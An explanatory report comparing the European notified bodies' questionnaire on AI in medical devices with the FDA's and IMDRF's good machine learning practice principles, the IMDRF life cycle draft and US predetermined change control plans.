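# The IG-NB AI questionnaire compared with FDA, IMDRF and standards-based frameworks for medical AI

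## What the notified bodies' questionnaire asks and what force it has

The questionnaire "Artificial Intelligence in Medical Devices" is a list of about 190 questions for manufacturers whose medical devices use artificial intelligence. Notified bodies, the private organisations that check medium- and high-risk devices against EU law before sale, wrote it to show manufacturers what their assessors expect. The German notified bodies published the early versions through their alliance, IG-NB. Since November 2024 IG-NB has published the text jointly with Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) and several standards organisations also have documents on how to develop medical AI and keep it safe. A company that sells in more than one market has to work with several of these documents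 at once.

### How a device reaches the EU market

An ordinary medical device can be sold in the EU without approval from a government agency. The manufacturer declares that the device meets the law and puts the CE mark on it. For most devices above the lowest risk class, it may do so only after a notified body has examined the evidence. This procedure, called conformity assessment, is governed by the MDR (2017/745) for medical devices and the IVDR (2017/746) for in vitro diagnostics, which are tests on samples such as blood or tissue.

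Annex I of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017) contains the general safety and performance requirements. Annexes II and III prescribe the technical documentation in which the manufacturer shows that its device meets them, and Annex VIII sets the rules for sorting devices into risk classes. Under Annex IX, a common route, the notified body audits the manufacturer's quality management system and assesses the technical documentation. If both pass, it issues a certificate and the manufacturer can sign its declaration of conformity. Software that suggests a diagnosis or a therapy is usually a medical device, as the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) explains, and it regularly falls into class IIa or higher, where a notified body must take part.

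A national authority must designate each notified body. In Germany that authority is the ZLG, the federal states' central office for health protection. In November 2024, 51 bodies held a designation under one or both regulations (Austrian National Public Health Institute, 2025).

IG-NB is a small organisation run by the TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's technical inspection companies. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), its entry in the German lobby register, lists ten members at the end of 2023 and fee income of 10,000 to 20,000 euros in 2025. IG-NB coordinates information between its members and the ZLG, and works towards a uniform interpretation of device law. Team-NB does similar work across Europe, and its membership list (Team-NB, 2026) includes large German bodies such as TÜV SÜD and TÜV Rheinland. The questionnaire is one of Team-NB's position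 papers, which the association describes as a means to harmonise best practices among notified bodies.

### From a consultancy's guideline to a joint text

Much of the questionnaire derives from a guideline by the Johner Institute, a German consultancy for device manufacturers. *Guideline for Manufacturers of Medical Devices using Machine Learning* (Johner and Molnar, 2019) lists criteria that an auditor can mark as met or not met. Johner and Molnar offered the list as a stopgap because the EU had no harmonised standard on AI and they expected one to take years. A product that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the law.

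The joint questionnaire does not credit the guideline but is almost certainly based on it. The chapters run in nearly the same order, and dozens of criteria reappear as questions, with "The manufacturer has" changed to "Does the manufacturer". The paragraph explaining the approach is almost word for word the same and still calls the document a "guideline". Andreas Purde and Abtin Rad of TÜV SÜD are listed as authors on both the 2019 guideline and the joint version, which has 33 authors.

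The notified bodies replaced the comments column in Johner and Molnar's 2019 guideline, which contained tips for auditors and worked examples, with references to laws and standards. They added a block on security and expanded clinical evaluation from two criteria to nine questions. They also dropped or weakened some demands. The 2019 guideline required manufacturers to document how they keep the development team away from the test data, while the joint version asks only how they ensure that test data played no part in training and validating the model. The instructions for use previously had to describe the training data, but now have to do so only "if useful".

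IG-NB released the first public version of the questionnaire, numbered 2, on 6 November 2020. A bibliography from the University of Marburg lists an edition of June 2022, and version 5.1 was the last that IG-NB issued alone. In August 2022 the Medical Device Coordination Group, the committee of member states' representatives that issues guidance on the two regulations, asked notified bodies to write common guidance for manufacturers preparing an application. Both associations responded with the joint text, adopting version 1 on 14 November 2024.

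Version 1.1 followed within four weeks. Team-NB (2024) replaced version 1 with it in the list of position papers issued on 10 December, but did not note what had changed. A large rewrite is unlikely in so short a time. Team-NB (2026) still listed version 1.1 as active on 30 June 2026, with no later edition.

### What assessors ask

Team-NB and IG-NB's *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Devices* (2024), the text of version 1 of the questionnaire, covers a device's life from development planning to withdrawal. Each question has a list of references under it, typically a clause of the MDR, the matching clause of the IVDR, and clauses of the established device standards: EN ISO 13485 on quality management, EN ISO 14971 on risk management, EN 62304 on the software life cycle and EN 62366-1 on usability.

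Most of the questionnaire applies general rules to AI. In the opening block, on competences, assessors ask whether the manufacturer has a list of all roles that deal directly or indirectly with AI, and whether it has identified the AI skills each role needs. These questions refer to clause 6.2 of EN ISO 13485, which requires staff to be competent for their work but does not mention machine learning. They are the notified bodies' interpretation of that clause for a company that employs data scientists.

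On intended use, the manufacturer has to state which parts of the device's medical purpose depend on AI and describe the patients, the users and the expected level of human oversight. The questions on inputs to risk management cover whether the device needs AI at all. Assessors want a list of alternative methods and, where a conventional method could serve the same purpose, evidence that the clinical benefit outweighs any additional risk from AI. The questionnaire cites section 1 of Annex I to the MDR, which requires a device's risks to be acceptable when weighed against its benefits.

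A later question in the same block concerns "performative prediction", where a model's output changes the outcome it predicts. In an earlier example from Johner and Molnar, an algorithm produces a prognosis, and the physician treats the patient earlier or better because of it. Data from such patients no longer show what would have happened without the software. Team-NB and IG-NB suggest that manufacturers map the possible effects in a causal diagram, watch for a shift in the data and, if necessary, observe a control group that the predictions do not affect.

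Manufacturers have to derive measurable quality criteria for the software from its intended use. For a classifier, these may be sensitivity (the share of ill patients it detects) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it correctly identifies as healthy). For a model that predicts a quantity, the criterion may be the mean absolute error. One provision the questionnaire cites is section 17.2 of Annex I, which requires manufacturers to develop software according to the state of the art. Manufacturers must also specify what the system does when its input doesn't meet the requirements.

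The security questions cover attacks that exploit the model rather than a programming error. An attacker may corrupt the training data (poisoning), craft an input that the model misclassifies (evasion), or reconstruct the model or its training data from its outputs (extraction). The general duty to analyse foreseeable hazards in section 3(b) of Annex I requires the manufacturer to identify which of these attacks apply.

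Data management is the largest block, with 38 questions. Assessors ask why the number of records is sufficient and why the data represent the target population. Where appropriate, the manufacturer should compare its data with figures from the "Federal Statistical Office", a German agency that the European edition still names. Assessors also ask whether the manufacturer has ruled out label leakage, in which something other than the disease reveals the right answer. In an example from Johner and Molnar, a ruler appears in every image of skin cancer, so a model can learn to recognise rulers. This block often cites BS/AAMI 34971, a guide to applying ISO 14971 to machine learning.

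About twenty questions, mostly on labelling and on the evaluation of models, have a slash where the reference should be, and only a few of these list a supplementary standard. For example, assessors ask how the manufacturer monitors whether the people who label the data remain capable and willing to do the work. They also ask whether the manufacturer has justified its final choice of model and explained why it did not use a simpler, more interpretable one. On these points the questionnaire is based on little more than the IG-NB's own view of good practice. A reference can also be wrong. One question on installation cites clause 7.8.3 of EN ISO 13485, but chapter 7 of that standard ends at 7.6.

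The part on accompanying materials is the most closely tied to the law. It cites section 23.4(b) of Annex I for the requirement that instructions for use name the patients, data or use cases for which the device is unsuitable. Usability tests include "whether users blindly trust the product or check the results", which accuracy figures do not measure. In clinical evaluation, based on Annex XIV of the MDR, manufacturers have to justify applying clinical data from one patient group to another, taking into account regional, ethnic and physiological differences.

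After release, the manufacturer needs a surveillance plan with thresholds at which it will act, in particular by reassessing the balance of risk and benefit. The plan must cover drift, a change over time in the input data or in what they imply that can make the outputs less accurate. It must also include checks that the reference diagnosis used to judge the model is still current, since medical practice changes. The questionnaire cites Articles 83 and 84 of the MDR, on post-market surveillance, for these points. The final block, on decommissioning, calls for a plan that settles who uninstalls the software, what happens to the data and which organisations need to know. The questionnaire cites no law for that plan, only a supplementary technical report on trustworthy AI.

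### Why the questionnaire has no pass marks

None of the questions sets a minimum sensitivity, a minimum number of patients or a maximum error. Team-NB and IG-NB place requirements on processes rather than products because, they explain, only a process-oriented approach covering every phase of the life cycle can make AI-based devices safe. The intended use determines what an assessment focuses on.

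There is a good technical reason for this. Johner and Molnar thought it hardly possible to specify how much data is enough, because that depends on factors such as the strength of the signal and, for classification, the number of examples of the rare class. A sensitivity acceptable in a program that sorts routine images for later review could be dangerous in one that rules out a stroke. Any minimum strict enough for ruling out a stroke would be arbitrary for sorting routine images.

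A manufacturer can answer every question and still not know whether its figures will satisfy the assessor. The questionnaire requires the manufacturer to choose a criterion and defend it against the state of the art, and two assessors could judge the same defence differently. The line between process and product is also less clear than the preamble suggests, because questions about the content of the instructions for use, or about hardening an algorithm against attack, concern the device itself. The legal test also concerns the device, which must meet Annex I however good the manufacturer's procedures are.

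### A voluntary text in the hands of the assessors

According to its preamble, the questionnaire "makes no claim to completeness or mandatory application", and it is not legally binding. Even the MDCG's guidance is not binding, as a notice at the front of its *Requirements relating to notified bodies* (2025) states, and the questionnaire comes from private associations, which have less official standing than the MDCG.

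The AI questionnaire's weight comes from who wrote it. *Cybersecurity for Medical Devices* (Küfner, Rad and colleagues, 2023), an earlier IG-NB questionnaire with the same disclaimer, lists its authors' employers. Several of those authors also wrote the AI questionnaire: Rad of TÜV SÜD, Andreas Schwab of TÜV Rheinland, Volker Sudmann of mdc and Markus Bianchi of DNV Medcert. A manufacturer that applies to one of these companies may well meet an assessor who helped draft the questions or who works with someone who did.

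Bayern Innovativ's *AI meets Medtech*, a guide for small companies partly funded by the Bavarian economics ministry, bases its checklist on a catalogue of questions for notified bodies. The catalogue's German title closely matches that of IG-NB's questionnaire. According to the guide, auditors ask these questions "in this or similar form" whenever the product file describes an AI component, and the file must contain documented answers to all that apply. The guide comes from a business promoter rather than a notified body, so it is better evidence of what manufacturers are told than of what happens in every audit.

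Manufacturers have some room to disagree with the questionnaire, because certification depends on the MDR or IVDR and a company may meet a requirement by a route other than the one a question implies. That argument should be easier to win over a question with a slash beneath it than over one that restates Annex I. But the notified body decides case by case whether it can certify an AI device, and a dispute takes time. The passage on devices that keep learning in use already works almost as a rule. Notified bodies do not currently regard these devices as certifiable unless the manufacturer keeps their operation within what it has validated.

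### The AI Act and the revision of the device regulations

The questionnaire takes its definition of an AI system from the EU's general AI law, the AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689), but leaves out the Act's specific requirements. Team-NB and IG-NB (2024) promised a comprehensive revision to add them, but said they overlap considerably with the existing rules for software. Team-NB's list of June 2026 does not include such a revision.

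The Act as first adopted would have applied its high-risk requirements to AI in medical devices from August 2027. *Notified bodies highlight issue that could ‘massively hinder’ AI regulation* (Taylor, 2025) reported Team-NB's warning that a shortage of organisations to review AI devices could hinder the Act. The Digital Omnibus of 2026, which amends the Act, postponed the date for medical devices to 2 August 2028. A revision of the MDR and IVDR that the European Commission proposed in December 2025 may matter more. It would move both regulations to a different section of the Act's Annex I, where most of the high-risk requirements do not apply directly, and AI rules would instead come through the device regulations. The European Parliament and the Council must still agree to the proposal, and the notified bodies were still lobbying on it in mid-2026. In its lobby entry of May, IG-NB opposes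 any further extension of the transition periods and any end to recertification. On 30 June, Team-NB published its own proposals for surveillance that adapts to a device's risk.

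## The questionnaire beside the GMLP principles and the IMDRF life cycle draft

In October 2021, three years before the joint questionnaire appeared, the FDA, Health Canada and the MHRA, Britain's medicines and devices regulator, published ten principles of Good Machine Learning Practice (GMLP). Their *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2021) is much shorter than the questionnaire, with a heading and a few sentences of explanation for each principle. The three agencies hoped that the IMDRF, a forum in which regulators agree on common, non-binding documents, would take the work further.

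IMDRF's *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (N88, 2025) revises the ten GMLP principles. IMDRF's 37-page draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (N93, 2026) explains how to apply them.

### What the principles gained in 2025

Al-Faruque and Mezher (2025), in *IMDRF finalizes good machine learning practice, software risk documents*, called the ten principles "practically identical" to those of 2021. The subjects and their order are the same, but much was added to the text under the headings. Principle 1 now begins with the device's intended use, whereas the 2021 version began with multidisciplinary expertise. Principle 2 now also covers usability, quality management, reproducible results and the ethical use of patient data. Under principle 3, the data used to monitor a device should represent its patients, as should the data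 used to train and test it.

The largest change is in principle 7, on people working with AI. In 2021 it applied only where a model had a "human in the loop". The IMDRF removed that condition and added overreliance, user error and foreseeable misuse. N88 also softened the wording on data collection protocols, from "should ensure" that the relevant patients are represented to "aim to ensure" it. The FDA now uses N88 as its point of reference, and its web page, *Good Machine Learning Practice for Medical Device Development*, directs readers to it.

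The IMDRF describes the principles as a "call to action" to standards organisations and regulators, whereas the notified bodies wrote their questions for manufacturers. The questionnaire's reference list includes neither the 2021 principles nor any IMDRF document. The European Commission and Germany's health ministry have members in the IMDRF's working group on AI, but no notified body does, according to the group's web page, *Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning-enabled*. Where the texts agree, it is most likely because both groups started from the same device standards and met the same problems.

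### The ten principles and the matching questions

The table pairs each principle in N88 with the closest questions in Team-NB and IG-NB's text. "6.4.1: 7" means question 7 in chapter 6.4.1. Because of a numbering error, the questions in 6.3.1 run from 9 to 24 and those in 6.3.4 from 9 to 14.

| N88 principle | Closest questions | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Intended use and multidisciplinary expertise | 5.1: 1–5; 6.1.1: 1–3; 6.1.2: 1–2 | Questions extend to roles and training records |
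| 2. Software engineering, device design, security | 6.2.4: 1–8; 6.3.4: 10–11; 6.4.4: 1–4; 6.5.1: 1–4 | Questions name particular attacks on models |
| 3. Representative data | 6.1.2: 4–6; 6.3.1: 14–17; 6.5.4: 8 | Very close |
| 4. Independent training and test data | 6.1.4: 14; 6.4.1: 4, 5, 7 | No demand for independence by patient or site |
| 5. Reference standards fit for purpose | 6.3.2: 1–8; 7.2: 9 | More on labellers, less on the standard's limits |
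| 6. Model suited to data and intended use | 6.4.2: 1–2; 6.4.3: 4, 7; 6.4.4: 9 | Questions add a defence against simpler models |
| 7. Performance of the human-AI team | 6.1.4: 17; 6.5.3: 1–3 | No measure of joint performance |
| 8. Testing in clinically relevant conditions | 6.4.3: 2; 6.5.4: 1, 3, 6 | Questions tie testing to clinical evaluation under EU law |
| 9. Clear, essential information for users | 6.5.2: 1–18 | Training data and quality criteria only "if useful" |
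| 10. Monitoring and control of retraining | 6.4.1: 2; 7.2: 3, 7, 9, 11 | Detailed on monitoring, thin on retraining |

### Test data and reference standards

A model's accuracy on test data is of little use unless the test resembles use on new patients. Principle 4 therefore covers all sources of dependence between training and test data, including "factors related to patients, sites, and data acquisition". Question 7 of chapter 6.4.1 is narrower, because assessors ask only how the manufacturer keeps the test data out of training and validation.

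A company could answer that question truthfully and still fall short of principle 4. Suppose it has four scans from each of 1,000 patients and randomly assigns 80% of the scans to training and the rest to testing. No scan is in both sets, but each test scan has three others from the same patient, and the chance that none of them is in the training set is about 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. More than 99% of the test scans therefore come from patients who also have scans in the training set, so the measured accuracy may well be too high. Splitting the data by patient solves this, but a model could still learn the quirks of one hospital's scanner. To detect that, the manufacturer needs test data from hospitals that contributed nothing to training.

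Assessors can approach the problem through questions about the risks of splitting the data (6.1.4: 14), stratification (6.4.1: 5) and the influence of the place of collection (6.3.1: 17), but none of these questions requires a split by patient or site. No question mentions external validation, a test on data from elsewhere, which IMDRF expects in proportion to the device's risk. Despite its 190 questions, the questionnaire is less strict on this point than the ten GMLP principles.

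Principle 5 concerns the reference standard, the accepted answer developers use to judge a model's output. For a program that detects cancer, this might be a biopsy result or the joint conclusion of several radiologists. Manufacturers should document why they chose the standard, understand its limitations and rely on broad consensus where there is one.

The notified bodies address the same subject through labelling, which means attaching the right answer to each record. Assessors ask eight questions about how the labels follow from the intended use, what criteria the labellers apply, how many labellers there are and what training they have, and how the manufacturer reviews their work. Five of the eight cite no law or standard. The questions are far more practical than principle 5, but none concerns the limits of the reference standard. If experts disagree about one image in ten, for example,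 well-trained labellers can follow the procedure and still produce doubtful labels.

Principle 5 does not cover how often the manufacturer checks whether the "ground truth or gold standard" is still current, which assessors ask about in question 9 of chapter 7.2.

### Users and the information they receive

Under principle 7, manufacturers should assess how well people and software perform together where the software will be used. One way is to compare doctors' decisions on the same cases with and without the software. The three questions in chapter 6.5.3 concern usability: whether users understand the instructions, whether they "blindly trust the product", and whether they recognise and understand its results correctly.

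Good answers to all three would not establish that the team performs well. Users who check every result may still decide worse with the software than without it, for example because they overrule it when it is right. The notified bodies ask about too much trust but not about too little. The IMDRF N93 draft lists both, along with fatigue from constant checking and the gradual loss of clinical knowledge. Another question partly fills the gap by requiring manufacturers to show in the clinical evaluation that the expected benefit is achieved (6.5.4: 1). For software that advises a doctor, this is hard to show without evidence from doctors using it.

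The IMDRF's N93 draft recommends study designs that measure the human-AI team, but for usability it also proposes silent testing, in which the software runs in a hospital while clinicians cannot see its output. This safely checks the model on real cases and its fit with the hospital's systems, but it cannot reveal overreliance because clinicians have no output to rely on.

The questionnaire and the GMLP principles differ more clearly on information for users. Principle 9 includes the characteristics of the training and test data and the model's performance in appropriate subgroups, such as older patients or people with a particular condition. In chapter 6.5.2 of the questionnaire, assessors ask for the training data, the model description and the quality criteria only "if useful". They also ask for the factors that can reduce quality, without that condition (6.5.2: 15).

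Manufacturers will often have the subgroup figures anyway, because assessors ask them to document quality metrics separately for different features, where applicable (6.4.3: 2). The next question is nearly identical. But these results go to the notified body in the technical documentation, which doctors do not read, and no question requires the manufacturer to share them with doctors.

For quality criteria, the words "if useful" are also hard to reconcile with the law. Team-NB and IG-NB cite section 23.4(e) of Annex I to the MDR, which requires the instructions for use to state the device's performance characteristics, with no exception for cases where they aren't useful. A manufacturer would be unwise to leave out its accuracy figures because of the questionnaire. The N93 draft is also cautiously worded, listing information that "may be needed" on the label. The list includes subgroup performance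 and the datasets used in pre-release testing, but does not name the training data.

### What only the questionnaire covers

Several questions have no counterpart in the ten GMLP principles. Assessors ask whether the manufacturer has considered alternatives to AI (6.1.4: 1), while principle 6 concerns the choice of a model after the manufacturer has decided to use one. They also ask about predictions that affect the outcomes they predict (6.1.4: 16), patients who withdraw consent to the use of their data (6.3.1: 23) and decommissioning (7.3: 1–2).

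The question on consent is one line long but difficult to answer. A company can delete a patient's record from its database, but this does not remove the record's effect on a model already trained on it. The notified bodies ask for a procedure without indicating whether it must include retraining. They cite only two clauses of EN ISO 13485 here, on the control of documents and records. They cite the EU's data protection regulation, the obvious authority on consent, three questions earlier, under the protection of patient data.

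The manufacturer must plan the device's decommissioning and assess the risks of withdrawing it. Patients may still depend on the device, users may make mistakes during the change, and other products may need its output. N88 refers repeatedly to the "total product life cycle" but does not cover decommissioning.

### The IMDRF's life cycle draft

The N93 draft is much closer to the questionnaire in detail. It divides the life of a device into eight steps:

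1. Planning and design
2. Data collection and management
3. Model building and tuning
4. Verification and validation, including clinical evaluation
5. Deployment
6. Operations and monitoring
7. Real-world performance evaluation
8. Sunsetting, the IMDRF's word for decommissioning

Quality management, risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity apply to all eight. An appendix lists the GMLP principles relevant to each step.

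Steps 6 and 7 involve different work. Monitoring is continuous and often automatic, with logs and alerts, while performance evaluation means structured studies of what happens in the clinic. In the IMDRF's example, the monitoring system indicates that a model is working as expected, but clinicians frequently override its output. The manufacturer should then find out why.

The IMDRF draft fills two of the gaps in the GMLP principles. It says manufacturers should consider during planning whether an AI model is the right tool or whether, for example, "a rules-based approach" would serve. It also has a chapter on sunsetting, with advice on warning users, offering alternatives and retaining data. The other two gaps remain mostly open. The draft leaves consent largely to local law, and its only warning about predictions that change their own outcome concerns feedback loops in models that continue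 to learn after release.

Much of the remaining detail in the draft also appears in the questionnaire, including inclusion and exclusion criteria for data, data cleaning, version control, the case for simpler models, and thresholds at which the manufacturer should act after release. The draft covers other topics that the notified bodies do not ask about. One is synthetic data, artificial records that developers use to supplement real ones, particularly for rare diseases. The IMDRF wants manufacturers to document how they generated such data, and doubts whether it can replace patient data in validation studies. Another is adapting a model to a particular hospital, either by adjusting settings within a tested range or by retraining it on local data.

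Despite this detail, the draft has less force than the questionnaire. The IMDRF states that the document is neither regulation nor guidance, does not interpret any jurisdiction's laws and does not imply that regulations are converging, although the trade press article *IMDRF drafts framework on best practices for using AI in medical devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) repeatedly calls it guidance. The draft usually states that "it is important for manufacturers to consider" something, and it refers to standards but not to provisions of law. An assessor who is dissatisfied with an answer to the questionnaire can often point to a clause of the MDR, whereas failure to follow N93 is not a ground for refusing a device a certificate.

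The IMDRF draft may still change. The working group submitted it to the IMDRF's management committee on 16 January 2026, according to IMDRF's *Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Working Group Update* (2026). The committee approved a 90-day consultation in Singapore in March, according to IMDRF's outcome statement (2026). The draft is dated 7 April, and the consultation ran from 11 April to 11 July. On the consultation page, IMDRF (2026) promised to consider the comments before finalising the document. In August the working group's page still listed the framework as a current work item, and no final version appears to have been published by early December.

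### Pretrained and generative models

Many manufacturers now adapt a pretrained model, or build a product around one, instead of training their own from scratch. A pretrained model has already learned from a large body of general data. The largest, called foundation models, can serve many purposes. Generative models produce text or images where an older device would produce a score or a category. In the introduction to N88, IMDRF warns that foundation models may come from outside the manufacturer's control, and that generative AI may make it fundamentally harder to demonstrate how well a device performs. Neither kind of model appears in the ten principles.

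The notified bodies' questionnaire has two questions on pretrained models. Assessors ask the manufacturer to describe any such model and show why its pretraining suits the task (6.4.4: 5), a question with only a slash in place of a reference. They also ask whether the manufacturer has defined performance requirements for a "pre-trained open-source AI tool" (6.5.1: 5). Read literally, this wording excludes the commercial models that companies rent over the internet. Version 1 of the questionnaire does not contain the word "generative".

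The general questions may cause more trouble for a generative device than these two. The manufacturer has to specify the expected range of outputs (6.2.1: 4), but free text has no simple range of values. It has to reproduce its test results (6.4.4: 2), although the same prompt can produce different answers. It also has to ensure that it delivers exactly the intended version (7.1: 1), and a supplier may replace the model on its servers while the device is in use. A company that cannot fix the version of its model will struggle to answer the questions convincingly.

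The N93 draft covers the subject most fully, though IMDRF concedes that it is not comprehensive for generative devices. Under the draft, manufacturers should examine a third-party model before using it, including the supplier's credibility, the model's origin and version history, how often the supplier updates it and how long the supplier will support it. They should also document known limitations, including hallucination (confident output with no basis in fact) and sensitivity to prompt wording. IMDRF also notes that general-purpose models have typically not been trained on data that represent the intended patients, and suggests fine-tuning (further training on more suitable data) as one way to reduce that gap.

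After release, it is hard to tell deterioration from the normal variation in a device's output. The IMDRF proposes metrics that allow for variation and a check that performance stays within acceptable bounds. It also suggests keeping records of prompts and responses, with privacy safeguards, to find out whether people are using the device for unintended purposes. The advice on measuring performance is weaker. For language models, the draft mentions coherence and perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, but a well-written and coherent answer can still recommend the wrong dose.

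Regulators have not settled how to regulate generative AI devices. In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on a "competency-based approach" to them (RAPS, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). By November it had received more than 500 comments, which gave widely differing advice (RAPS, *GenAI*). In October, American and British officials were still discussing frameworks better suited to these products (RAPS, *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*).

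### Two meanings of "validation"

A manufacturer that works with both the questionnaire and the IMDRF's texts will find "validation" used in conflicting ways. Machine learning developers usually train a model on one set of data, use a second set, called "validation data", to compare versions and adjust settings, and keep a third for a final test. In device regulation, validation comes at the end and means objective evidence that a product consistently meets the requirements for its intended use.

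Team-NB and IG-NB use "validation" in both the developers' sense and the regulatory sense. The chapters on data refer to "training, validation and test data" without defining the terms, and question 7 of 6.4.1 makes sense only if validation is part of development. Elsewhere, they use the regulatory sense when they write that a manufacturer must validate software before putting it on the market. The AI Act also uses the developers' sense, defining validation data as data for evaluating a trained system and tuning it.

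The IMDRF chose the regulatory meaning of "validation" in a 2022 document on key terms, which the N93 draft quotes. The 2022 document advises against using the word for training and tuning in the context of medical devices, and recommends that anyone who does so make the context clear. The draft accordingly describes the three sets as being for "training, tuning and validation".

"Validation data" can thus mean opposite things in two documents about the same device. The IMDRF requires it to be independent of the data used to develop the model, while the notified bodies use the term for data that is usually part of development. A company that reports 95% accuracy "on the validation set" may therefore be describing its final evidence or a figure it spent months optimising, which is likely to be too high. The simplest remedy is to call the middle set "tuning data" in the technical documentation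 and note there that the questionnaire and the AI Act call it validation data.

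## Changing a model after authorisation in the United States and the EU

A manufacturer that detects drift in its model will usually want to retrain it. The new version may be more accurate, but the FDA or notified body examined only the earlier one. GMLP principle 10 and the N93 draft cover monitoring and retraining but do not specify who must approve the retrained model. In the US, the FDA can authorise a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) for future changes together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make those changes without returning for approval. The EU's current device regulations have no equivalent of the PCCP.

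### The legal basis in the United States

AI devices reach the US market by three main routes. Under the 510(k) route, the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, called the predicate. De Novo classification is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk, and premarket approval (PMA) is for the highest-risk devices. A later change to a 510(k) device needs a new submission if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. For a PMA device, any change that affects safety or effectiveness generally needs a supplement to the original application.

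Congress created an exception in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A manufacturer needs no new 510(k) or PMA supplement for a change that is consistent with a PCCP the FDA has cleared or approved. The device must keep its intended use, and a 510(k) device must remain substantially equivalent to its predicate. The FDA may require the plan to include labelling, performance requirements and a duty to notify if the device does not work as intended. Section 515C covers devices of all kinds, not only those with AI. The FDA had accepted PCCPs in some submissions before the law, as Al-Faruque reported in *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* (2026).

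The statute also keeps changes that the FDA has not reviewed out of 510(k) comparisons. A competitor that uses the device as its predicate must compare its own product with the device as it was before any changes under the plan. A changed version can become a predicate only after the FDA clears it in a later submission.

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that a plan for an AI device contain three parts: a description of modifications, a modification protocol and an impact assessment. The edition issued on 18 August 2025 recommends the same three. The recommendations are not binding, but a manufacturer must follow its plan once the FDA has authorised it. Departing from the plan would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded" under US law, and the FDA could seize it or seek an injunction.

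In October 2023 the FDA, Health Canada and the MHRA agreed on five guiding principles for predetermined change control plans (PCCPs). A PCCP should be focused and bounded, risk-based, evidence-based and transparent, and should take the device's whole life cycle into account.

### The three parts of a plan

In the description of modifications, the manufacturer lists each planned change, the reason for it and the performance the changed device should reach. The FDA recommends that the list contain a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. The manufacturer also states how often it expects to update the device, and whether all users will receive the same version or the model will adapt to a particular hospital or patient.

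The modification protocol covers data, retraining, performance evaluation and updates for each change. The manufacturer explains how it will collect new data, establish the right answers and keep the test data away from developers. The FDA generally expects test data to come from several sites that did not supply the training or tuning data. The notified bodies' questionnaire does not require this. A manufacturer that wants to reuse test data should explain how it will prevent developers from learning too much about them.

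The protocol identifies which parts of the model may change during retraining and what will trigger retraining, such as drift or a certain quantity of new data. The manufacturer sets the metrics, statistical tests and acceptance criteria for performance evaluation in advance. It compares each new version with both the original device and the previous version. Comparing it only with the previous version would allow a slow decline. For example, if each update could lose one percentage point of sensitivity, five updates could lose five percentage points in total.

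The protocol should also commit the manufacturer to recording any failed test and withholding the change. The FDA accepts a repeat test only if an analysis of the cause shows that the failure was unrelated to the specifics of the plan. The part on updates describes how the manufacturer will deliver the new version to users, what it will tell them and how it will monitor the device afterwards. The FDA suggests asking whether the manufacturer can return devices to an earlier version.

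The impact assessment compares the benefits and risks of the changes, both individually and together. Assessing them together matters because two changes that pass their own tests may interact. For example, retraining for a new scanner could reduce accuracy in a group of patients that another planned change was meant to help.

### Which changes qualify

The FDA considers three types of change potentially suitable. The first is better measured performance after retraining on new data of the same kind. The second is a change to inputs, such as making the software work with another make or model of imaging equipment. The third covers certain changes in use, such as a claim for a specific group within the population for which the FDA has already authorised the device. Suitability depends on the device's risks, so the FDA may accept a change for one device and refuse it for another.

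Manufacturers may include automatic updates in their plans, in which software changes the model without a human decision each time. The FDA promises only to "consider" such plans. It suggests clear limits on how far the updates can go and recommends discussing them with the agency before submission. A device could even adapt continuously as it receives new data. The FDA does not exclude this, but it does not describe what evidence would be enough.

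A manufacturer will probably still need a new submission if it makes a significant change that is not in the PCCP, or if it does not follow the protocol. It generally needs one to change the PCCP itself too. If the FDA and the manufacturer cannot agree on a PCCP during review, the manufacturer can withdraw it and still obtain authorisation for the device.

The FDA also published a broader draft guidance on AI devices in January 2025, covering their life cycle and the content of marketing submissions. The agency's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* places the final version on the B-list, which has lower priority than the A-list. A final PCCP guidance for medical devices in general is on the A-list.

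### What notified bodies ask about changes

Team-NB and IG-NB start from the rule that a manufacturer must validate software before placing it on the market. If a device continues to learn, its performance generally changes. Changes that "exceed a threshold" may count as significant and require a new conformity assessment before the changed device goes on the market. The notified bodies do not define this threshold, so a manufacturer cannot tell from the questionnaire whether a two-percentage-point gain in sensitivity would exceed it, or whether only a loss would matter.

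The notified bodies are stricter about models that update themselves in the field. They explain that manufacturers have found it difficult to prove that such devices conform to the law, and they consider these devices "certifiable" only within the validated scope. A device that adjusts a setting within a fully tested range might meet this condition, but one that can rewrite its model without such limits would not.

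This restriction does not apply to a manufacturer that retrains a model on its own premises, tests it and releases a new fixed version, but the ordinary rules on changes do. For class III devices and certain implants, whose files the notified body examines individually, section 4.10 of Annex IX to the MDR requires the notified body to approve changes that could affect the safety or performance of an approved device. The notified body decides whether the changes need a new conformity assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. For most devices in classes IIa and IIb, section 2.4 requires the manufacturer to report plans for substantial changes to its quality management system or the range of devices covered.

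The questionnaire contains the following questions on change control and drift. The right-hand column shows where a manufacturer would cover the same subject in a PCCP.

| Question | What assessors ask about | Nearest part of a PCCP |
|---|---|---|
| 6.1.1: 6 | An AI life cycle process that continues after release | The plan as a whole |
| 6.3.3: 8 | Control of changes to data pre-processing | Data management |
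| 6.3.4: 10–11 | Version control of data sets and data-processing software | Data management |
| 6.4.1: 2 | Handling of changes to parameters and model architecture, before and after release | Retraining |
| 6.4.4: 1, 3 | Version control of the model, training code and third-party libraries | Retraining |
| 6.5.2: 16 | Description of updates in the instructions for use | Update procedures |
| 7.2: 3 | Thresholds at which the manufacturer must act | Performance monitoring |
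| 7.2: 7 | Whether data in the field match the expected or training data | Monitoring and triggers for retraining |
| 7.2: 9 | Whether the reference standard is still current | Data management |
| 7.2: 11 | Drift, changes in intended purpose over time and foreseeable misuse | Monitoring and triggers for retraining |

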